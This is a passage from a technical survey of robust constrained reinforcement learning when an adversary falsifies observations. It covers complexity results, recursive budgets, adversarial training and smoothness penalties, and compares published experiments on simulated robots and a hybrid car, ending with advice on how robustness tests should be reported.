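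In this construction the adversary usually cannot show the agent the true state, but the problem is no easier when it can. Let B(s) be the set of all states that produce the same POMDP observation as s, including s itself. The adversary can always show the same member of each set, so the agent can do no better than in the POMDP. The agent can do equally well by treating all members of a set alike. Norm balls can produce such sets if states that share an observation are close together and far from all other states.

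The result carries over to SA-CMDPs because a budget of at least c_max/(1−γ) never restricts the agent. Finding a robustly feasible policy can be just as hard, even with a single budget. If the cost of each step is the highest possible reward minus the actual reward, a policy stays within budget exactly when its total reward reaches a certain threshold. Deciding whether a robustly feasible policy exists is then as hard as deciding whether a policy for the POMDP can reach that threshold.

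Some cases are easier:

- If the attacker can change the state, actions or rewards but not the observations, and only reward matters, McMahan and colleagues find an optimal defence in polynomial time. The attacker sees the agent's actual action before changing it, so randomising does not help the agent. This reasoning does not carry over directly to budgets, which can require randomising.
- If no observation can appear in two different states, the agent can always identify the state, and the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP.
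- If the starting state is known and transitions are deterministic, the agent can work out the current state from its own actions, as on the alternating road. It can then earn the ordinary optimal reward under any attack.
- If the agent can avoid the states where attacks are possible without losing reward, it should. In McMahan and colleagues' lava grid, the optimal defence passes between the two unguarded regions and still earns 3, as much as without attacks.

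In other cases, a designer can limit the agent's memory and accept a policy that is only locally optimal. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) do this in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* for problems with hundreds of thousands of states, where each transition or observation probability lies in a known interval. They solve a series of linear approximations, then check exactly whether the controller reaches its reward target for all allowed probabilities.

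Their method requires every possible observation to have positive probability, but an SA-CMDP adversary can give some observations zero probability. Imposing a small minimum probability makes little difference. With a minimum of 0.001, the worst-case cost of the driver who is optimal without attacks is 4.996 under total confusion, compared with the exact value of 5.

### When the budget depends on what might have happened

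Constrained POMDPs have a further difficulty even without an adversary. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover that can explore a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, in which case it incurs a cost of 10. The cost budget is 5. A sensor reports whether A is rocky, with 80% accuracy.

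The expected cost of A is 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of no rocks. Entering A regardless of the report has an expected cost of 5, exactly the budget, and is the optimal policy in a simplified version of the problem, with a reward of 12. Half the time, therefore, the rover enters A after a report of rocks, when the expected cost exceeds the budget, even though a safer tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

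The cause is a failure of optimal substructure, the property that the remaining part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. An expected cost of 8 after a report of rocks is acceptable only because the cost would have been 2 after the other report, so a planner cannot solve the two cases separately. Replanning after the report does not help much. The rover then avoids A when there are probably rocks, but it has already given up a different first move that would have led to a total reward of 10. In the tests, a planner that earned 12.00 without replanning earned 6.12 with it.

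Ho and colleagues therefore apply the budget again after every history h_t that can occur:

expected cost so far, given h_t + γ^t × expected future cost from h_t ≤ κ.

The remaining budget starts at κ. After each step, the agent subtracts the expected cost of that step and divides the result by γ. The remaining budget and the belief together contain everything the agent needs, so dynamic programming works again. The agent also no longer needs to randomise to act optimally. Every action a randomised policy might take must stay within the remaining budget on its own, so the agent can choose the best one.

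The next table compares their algorithm with a planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs. Their algorithm had no violations, meaning runs in which the remaining budget becomes negative.

| Problem | Reward, ordinary budget | Runs with a violation | Reward, recursive budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Larger tunnel problem | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |
| Tiger behind a door | −1.69 | 75% | −5.75 |
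| Rock sampling, 5 × 5 grid | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 7 × 7 grid | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |

The reward loss ranges from 2% on the smaller rock-sampling grid to 39% on the larger one. The actual cost of a run can still exceed the budget, because the recursive limit applies to expected cost given what the agent has observed. The algorithm may fail to terminate on some problems, although it found policies for all the problems tested.

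Requiring the recursive limit to hold under every observation attack would be much stricter. For any sequence of observations on the road with total confusion, an adversary could show each observation exactly when the road is narrow, so a driver who sees that sequence may have been on narrow road throughout. Every fast step then counts in full towards the budget, and the driver can get a reward of at most 1 in any run, whereas the limit on average cost allowed an expected reward of 2.

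### Learning with a limited window of the past

Approximate methods for constrained POMDPs can produce policies that exceed the budget. Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, replace the continuous range of beliefs with a finite grid, and the resulting policies exceed the budget in some of the simulated problems.

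*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, published in October 2026, provides the first guarantees that limit both lost reward and constraint violation after a finite amount of learning. The agent keeps only its last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treats this window as the state of an ordinary CMDP. The method assumes that old information fades. If two agents start with different beliefs but then take the same action and see the same observation, the total variation distance between their beliefs must shrink to at most a fraction q < 1 of what it was. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the window then changes the reward and cost of a policy by at most

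δ = 2q^l/(1−γ)².

If the designer lowers the budget by δ during training, any policy that meets the lower budget also meets the original one. After K updates, the average loss of reward and the average violation are of order 1/√K, plus terms for the window and for errors in estimating values. These are averages over all the policies produced during training, so the final policy may still exceed the budget.

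Making the bound on δ small can require a very long window. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the bound is 12.5 for l = 4, which is more than the highest possible total cost of 10. The bound first falls below 0.1 at l = 11. With five observations and four actions, there are about 10^15 possible windows of that length.

Short windows did better in the experiments than this bound suggests. The agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid and sees one of five labels, such as "near-hazard", instead of its position. The budget for time in unsafe cells is 0.692. With full observation, the best policy earns a reward of 4.162 and uses the whole budget. A planner that tracks its belief over all 49 cells earns 3.426 and uses 0.684 of the budget's 0.692, so partial observation reduces the reward by about 18%. The true loss may be slightly smaller because the planner is approximately optimal.

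The learning algorithm approached the planner's reward as the window grew, but not within the budget:

| Past actions kept, l | Average reward | Average cost above budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

With l = 4, the average cost is still about a third over the budget after 10,000 updates. These runs used the original budget without a safety margin. In separate tests with l = 3, training with a lower budget reduced both the cost and the reward.

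The sensor in this grid makes random errors at a known rate, and the guarantee does not cover an adversary who adapts to the policy. Even a fixed attack can violate the assumption that old information fades. On the alternating road, suppose one driver believes the next stretch is narrow and another believes it is wide. If the sensor always shows N, the two drivers will disagree forever, and q cannot be below 1.

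## Computing a robust policy and testing it

Because finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, designers of large systems train a neural network against an approximate adversary and then test the result. This approach often lowers the cost under attack by a factor of ten or more, but it does not prove that the policy stays within budget under every attack. Later tests have contradicted some of the early ones.

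### The training loop

The loop below follows Liu and colleagues, with two added precautions: a lower budget during training and extra training at the final ε.

1. Choose the perturbation set, its final size ε and the budget κ. Set the training budget slightly below κ.
2. Start with a small ε. Run the current policy in a simulator while an attack falsifies its observations.
3. Update the policy to increase V_r − λV_c on these attacked runs.
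4. Raise λ if the average cost was over the training budget, and lower it otherwise.
5. Retrain the critic that guides the attack, and recompute the attack against the new policy.
6. Increase ε slightly and return to step 2. Continue training for some time after ε reaches its final value.
7. Freeze the policy and test it against attacks that were not used in training.

For step 3, Liu and colleagues use PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. A feedback controller sets λ based on the current gap between cost and budget, the accumulated past gap and the rate of change. This dampens the oscillation that simpler multiplier updates cause. PPO does not need critics that evaluate individual actions, so Liu and colleagues train these only for the attack.

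Liu and colleagues increase ε linearly because a strong attack at the start can keep the policy from exploring. The last part of this schedule can matter most. On the road with widths of 3 and 5 metres, the highest reward a driver can guarantee drops from 6 to 2 when the sensor error reaches 1 metre. If training stopped as soon as ε reached 1, the driver would have practised only the easier problem, with errors below 1 metre.

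### Attacked runs, smoothness penalties and worst-case critics

Training on attacked runs teaches the policy how to respond to the observations the attack produces. It takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run throughout data collection. Liu and colleagues used four processors per agent, and training took between 4 hours and 7 days. They also warn that this kind of training may be unstable in complex, high-dimensional problems.

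A smoothness penalty discourages the policy from responding differently to true and false observations, and training with it uses runs without attacks. It penalises harmless changes of action as well as harmful ones, and the designer has to choose its weight.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adjusts this weight automatically in a setting with reward but no cost budget. It treats the weight as a Lagrange multiplier that rises when an estimated bound on the reward lost to attacks exceeds a tolerance, and falls otherwise. In a simulated walking task, this increased the lowest average reward under three families of attack from 401 to 3,866, while the attack-free reward fell from 6,129 to 5,763.

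The other option is the worst-case cost critic of Xu and colleagues, which makes the multiplier λ respond to the estimated worst-case cost instead of the cost under a particular attack.

However, a policy trained only on accurate observations does not learn how to respond to false ones, even if the worst-case cost is known to be too high. Suppose a driver on the original road trains with an accurate sensor and a worst-case critic. During training the road is always wide when the driver sees W, so the driver never has a reason to slow down on seeing W. Raising λ only makes the driver slower on seeing N, and the worst-case cost under total confusion stays at 5.

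A worst-case critic therefore needs to be combined with attacked runs, as in Xu and colleagues' method, or with a smoothness penalty. Andam and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In a simulated running task, a policy trained with a worst-case critic alone earned 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the strongest attack. With a smoothness penalty added, it earned 4,786 without an attack and at least 4,397 under attack.

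### What the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers every allowed attack, but only if the final policy stays within budget under the exact attack that maximises its cost. A gradient search with an imperfect critic may not find that attack, and staying within budget during training is not enough to establish this.

The road with total confusion shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the training attack always shows W. The driver learns to go fast with probability 0.2 on seeing W, and the measured cost is 1, exactly the budget. The driver never sees N in training, so training does not change how the driver responds to it. If the driver happens to go fast with probability 0.9 on seeing N, an adversary who always shows N causes a cost of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. The cost is the same when nobody attacks and the sensor is accurate, because the driver then sees N on every narrow stretch.

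Recomputing the attack for the current policy corrects this error. The driver is more dangerous when it sees N, so a cost-maximising attack would show N on a narrow road and the driver would learn to slow down. If the policy is a neural network, however, each update can also change its response to other observations, so the designer still has to check the final policy.

Adding attack-free runs to the training data also helps, but only if the budget applies to each kind of run separately. Suppose half the training runs use an accurate sensor, the attack makes the sensor always show W in the other half, and λ controls only the average cost. The driver then earns the most by never going fast when it sees N and going fast with probability 0.4 when it sees W. The cost is 0 with the accurate sensor and 2 under the attack. The average is 1, so training appears to have succeeded, even though the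 cost under the attack is twice the budget.

### The first experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested the model in experiments published in 2022 and 2023. They simulated a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" robot in two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earns rewards for moving quickly between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns rewards for following a circle that extends beyond the safe area and incurs a cost whenever it leaves that area. The cost limit was 5. The perturbation size ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant in both training and testing.

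They trained each method with five random seeds and ran 50 episodes per seed under each attack. Besides the cost- and reward-maximising attacks, they used random noise, an attack that changes the policy's action as much as possible, and a version of it that acts only in high-risk states. The table compares standard training with adversarial training against the cost-maximising attack.

| Task | Attack-free reward, standard | Attack-free reward, adversarial | Cost under cost attack, standard | Cost under cost attack, adversarial | Cost under reward attack, adversarial |
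|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 184.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 79.0 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 65.6 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 38.6 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 24.1 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 67.4 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

Adversarial training succeeded most clearly on Car-Run, where it prevented the rise in cost from 0.16 to about 184 and reduced the attack-free reward by only 10%. The reward fell much more on the Circle tasks, by 40% for the car and 56% for the drone.

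The adversarially trained policies had an average cost below 5 in all six tasks under the attack they had trained against. Under the reward-maximising attack, their average cost was above 5 in five of the six. These costs are undiscounted, so some of the policies may still meet a discounted limit. The discount factor of 0.995 used in training roughly halves a cost spread evenly over 300 steps. After discounting, the drone's costs would probably still exceed 5 in both of its tasks.

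Policies trained against the reward-maximising attack did better in some respects. Their average cost was below 5 in five of the six tasks under that attack, and in four under the cost-maximising attack. But on Drone-Circle, the simpler attack that changes the action as much as possible raised their average cost to 12.3, more than either critic-based attack did.

Part of the lost reward is due to how aggressive the standard policy was. Liu and colleagues repeated the Car-Circle test with FOCOPS, another training algorithm, whose standard policy earned 304 without an attack, compared with 447 for PPO. After adversarial training against the reward-maximising attack, the FOCOPS policy earned 306 without an attack, and its cost under that attack fell from 48.9 to 0.8.

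Making the policy more random did not help. Liu and colleagues also trained car policies with SAC, an algorithm that gives a bonus for randomness, using four weights for the bonus. On Car-Circle, the most random policy had a cost of about 113 under the cost-maximising attack, the highest of the four. This is a reason for caution about the smoothness bounds, which generally improve when a policy acts more randomly.

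### Mixed results for smoothness penalties

In Liu and colleagues' tests, smoothness penalties worked well in some tasks and failed in others. On Car-Run, the usual penalty cut the cost under the cost-maximising attack from 184 to 14, and a version that used that attack to choose the false observations cut it to 3. On Car-Circle, the usual penalty increased the cost from 39 to 126. On Ant-Run, it made almost no difference under the reward-maximising attack.

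Some penalised policies learned almost nothing. On Ant-Circle, penalties based on the cost- and reward-maximising attacks left the robot with a reward of about 0.6, compared with 187 after standard training. These policies had no cost under attack because the robot hardly did anything.

Liu and colleagues blame the way the penalty is applied. The reward-maximising attack picks a false observation that would normally call for high-reward behaviour. The penalty then trains the policy to respond to that observation as it does to the less rewarding true state. But the same observation can also be accurate, and the policy learns to avoid high-reward behaviour in that case too. The cost-maximising attack can cause the same problem, because high-cost behaviour often earns a high reward.

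In 2026, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* independently tested the trained policies that Liu and colleagues had released and reached a different ranking. Its attacker cannot inspect or query the policy. It learns which states a safe controller avoids from 20 recorded safe runs and its own practice in the simulator. It then trains a substitute policy and looks for false observations that would steer the substitute towards those states.

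| Training method | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Usual smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty with cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

The figures are average costs per episode. On Drone-Run, both adversarially trained drones had higher costs than the standard one. The smoothness penalties lowered the cost in every task but again had a drawback, as attack-free reward on Drone-Run fell from 1,137 to 553.

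These results show that protection at one ε may disappear at a larger one, but they do not refute the original experiments. The perturbation size was 0.10, twice the training value for the car and four times that for the drone, so the adversary could produce observations that training had never covered. There was also only one trained policy per method and task. The best car policy was less secure than its cost of 0.8 suggests, since an attacker with access to its gradients raised the cost to 7.5.

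Driving more slowly offered some protection without adversarial training. Cars trained with FOCOPS earned rewards of 721 to 794 on the running task, compared with 853 for the standard car, and had no cost under attack at ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, while the standard car's was 257.

The same attack also worked on a small physical robot with no special defence. It altered the encoded camera image and speed readings, and the robot left an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. Random changes of the same maximum size did not make the robot leave the track in any of five runs. The experiment did not test whether any of the defences would work on real hardware.

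### Training against linked perturbations

Xu and colleagues (2026) designed their method, TCRL, for attacks whose perturbations are linked from one step to the next. It combines the worst-case cost critic with two conditions on the agent's rewards. One limits how strongly rewards at different times are correlated, and the other limits how quickly the spread of recent rewards can change. These conditions are meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict, but they would not stop an attacker who already has an accurate reward critic.

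The experiments used a ball and a car in the Run and Circle tasks, with 10 seeds and 50 episodes for each result. They also included a rerun of Liu and colleagues' adversarial training against the cost-maximising attack. The training again greatly reduced the cost under that attack in most tasks, for example from 76.4 to 8.6 on Ball-Circle.

The main comparison uses a linked attack that tries to lower the reward and raise the cost. On Ball-Circle, the earlier method had an average cost of 25.3 and TCRL had 3.8. TCRL also earned more reward, 709 compared with 522, but the standard deviations were 254 and 375. The cost-maximising attack without links gave the opposite ranking:

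| Task | Linked attack, earlier method | Linked attack, TCRL | Cost attack, earlier method | Cost attack, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each method did better against the kind of attack it had trained on. Judged by the highest cost that any tested attack caused, TCRL is better for the ball and worse for the car.

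The table also shows that the attacks were not the strongest possible. An exact cost-maximising attack would produce at least as much cost as the linked attack, but the tested version produced much less for the earlier method on the two ball tasks.

On Car-Run, the linked attack was supposed to minimise the reward minus a fraction of the cost, but it increased TCRL's reward from 760 to 900 and its cost by only 0.18. Leaving the observations unchanged would have come closer to this goal. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's cautious strategy, but a poor attack is at least as likely an explanation.

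The printed method is also inconsistent. The worst-case Bellman operator correctly takes the maximum cost over the actions an attack can trigger, but the formula for the critic's training target takes the minimum. The conference abstract by Xu and colleagues contains the same mismatch. If the code uses the maximum, this is only a misprint.

If the code does use the minimum, the critic's estimates could make dangerous policies look safe. For example, a driver under total confusion who always goes fast on seeing W and never on seeing N has a true worst-case cost of 5. A critic trained with the minimum would estimate the cost as if the adversary always triggered the lower-cost action after the current step. Its estimates would be 1 from a narrow start and 0 from a wide one, which average 0.5, well within the budget of 1.

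Removing the worst-case cost constraint from TCRL raised the cost on Ball-Circle under the linked attack from 3.8 to 17.5. Removing the two reward conditions instead lowered the cost to 0 and the reward from 709 to 588. These results suggest that the cost constraint provides most of the safety and that the reward conditions mainly increase the reward.

### An application to hybrid cars

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applies Liu and colleagues' methods to a simulated Toyota hybrid. The controller observes the car's speed and battery charge and chooses the engine power. Its reward is minus the fuel used, and it incurs a cost when the charge leaves an allowed range. Battery charge is a natural test case because a car can't measure it directly, only estimate it from quantities such as voltage and current.

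The car followed a standard European test cycle of 10.93 kilometres. Yan and Sun compared seven training methods, using four seeds and a perturbation size of 0.015. If charge is measured as a fraction of capacity, this is an error of 1.5 percentage points. An error of 0.015 metres per second in the speed would be negligible, so the effect of the perturbation depends on how the two readings are scaled.

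| Training method | Fuel without attack | Cost without attack | Cost under reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 334 g | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| Random noise | 345 g | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial, cost attack | 342 g | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial, reward attack | 341 g | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Usual smoothness penalty | 324 g | 30.1 | 43.8 |

Training against the reward-maximising attack cut the cost under that attack by two thirds and raised fuel use by only 2%. The usual smoothness penalty saved fuel but let the charge go far outside its range, even without an attack. A penalty based on the reward-maximising attack failed: fuel use averaged over 1,100 grams and the cost was about 200.

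Yan and Sun conclude that all the methods except this last one solved the problem. That is hard to reconcile with a cost of 30 when the stated aim was close to 0. The adversarial results are more encouraging, but they come from one simulated car on one fixed route. Yan and Sun acknowledge that random sensor errors are much closer to current driving conditions than deliberate attacks are. They expect attacks to become more plausible if controllers move to the cloud.

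### What a convincing test must report

A convincing test freezes the policy and trains new attacks against it, including kinds not used to train the policy. Andam and colleagues, for example, used 2,328 attackers for each training method and task, from three families with many settings. This took about 1,382 processor-hours per method and task, and more than 33,000 in total. No single family was the strongest against every policy, so testing with only one could have missed serious weaknesses.

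Their study also shows why the final test should be separate from policy selection. They ran the full set of attacks on several candidate policies and reported the one that did best. Some of that policy's advantage may be luck, which a new set of attacks would reveal.

The main result should be the highest cost under any attack, because an average over attacks can hide a violation. On Drone-Circle, the policy that Liu and colleagues trained against the cost-maximising attack had an average cost of 4.0 over five attacks, below the limit of 5, but its cost under the reward-maximising attack was 11.2.

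Readers also need results for each training run. On Car-Circle, the cost under the cost-maximising attack averaged 1.44, with a standard deviation of 3.48 over five seeds and 50 episodes each. If this variation came entirely from differences between episodes, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the mean would be about 1.9. If it came entirely from differences between the five trained policies, the upper end would be about 5.8, which is over the limit. Readers cannot tell which is closer to the truth without separate figures for each seed.

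The number of test runs needed to show that a policy meets its budget depends on how far its expected cost is below that budget. On the road with total confusion, the optimal robust driver has an expected cost of exactly 1, so no number of test drives can show that the cost is below the budget. If the driver trains to a budget of 0.8 instead, the guaranteed reward falls from 2 to 1.6. About 105 test drives under the worst attack are then enough for a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the expected cost is below 1.

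A test report should also include the reward and cost without an attack, since a robot that stands still may incur no cost under any attack. Results for several values of ε, including some above the training value, show how suddenly the protection fails. The report should state how long the search for each attack ran and whether a longer search found more damaging attacks. If a restricted attack does more damage than an unrestricted one, the unrestricted search needs improvement before anyone relies on its results.

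Finally, the designer can run the same code on a small problem with a known answer. On the road with total confusion, training should produce a driver who goes fast with probability 0.2 after either observation. The attack code should also find the cost of 4.5 for the driver who never trained on N. A failed check reveals an error that would be much harder to find in a robot simulation, though code that passes both checks may still not work on a large network.
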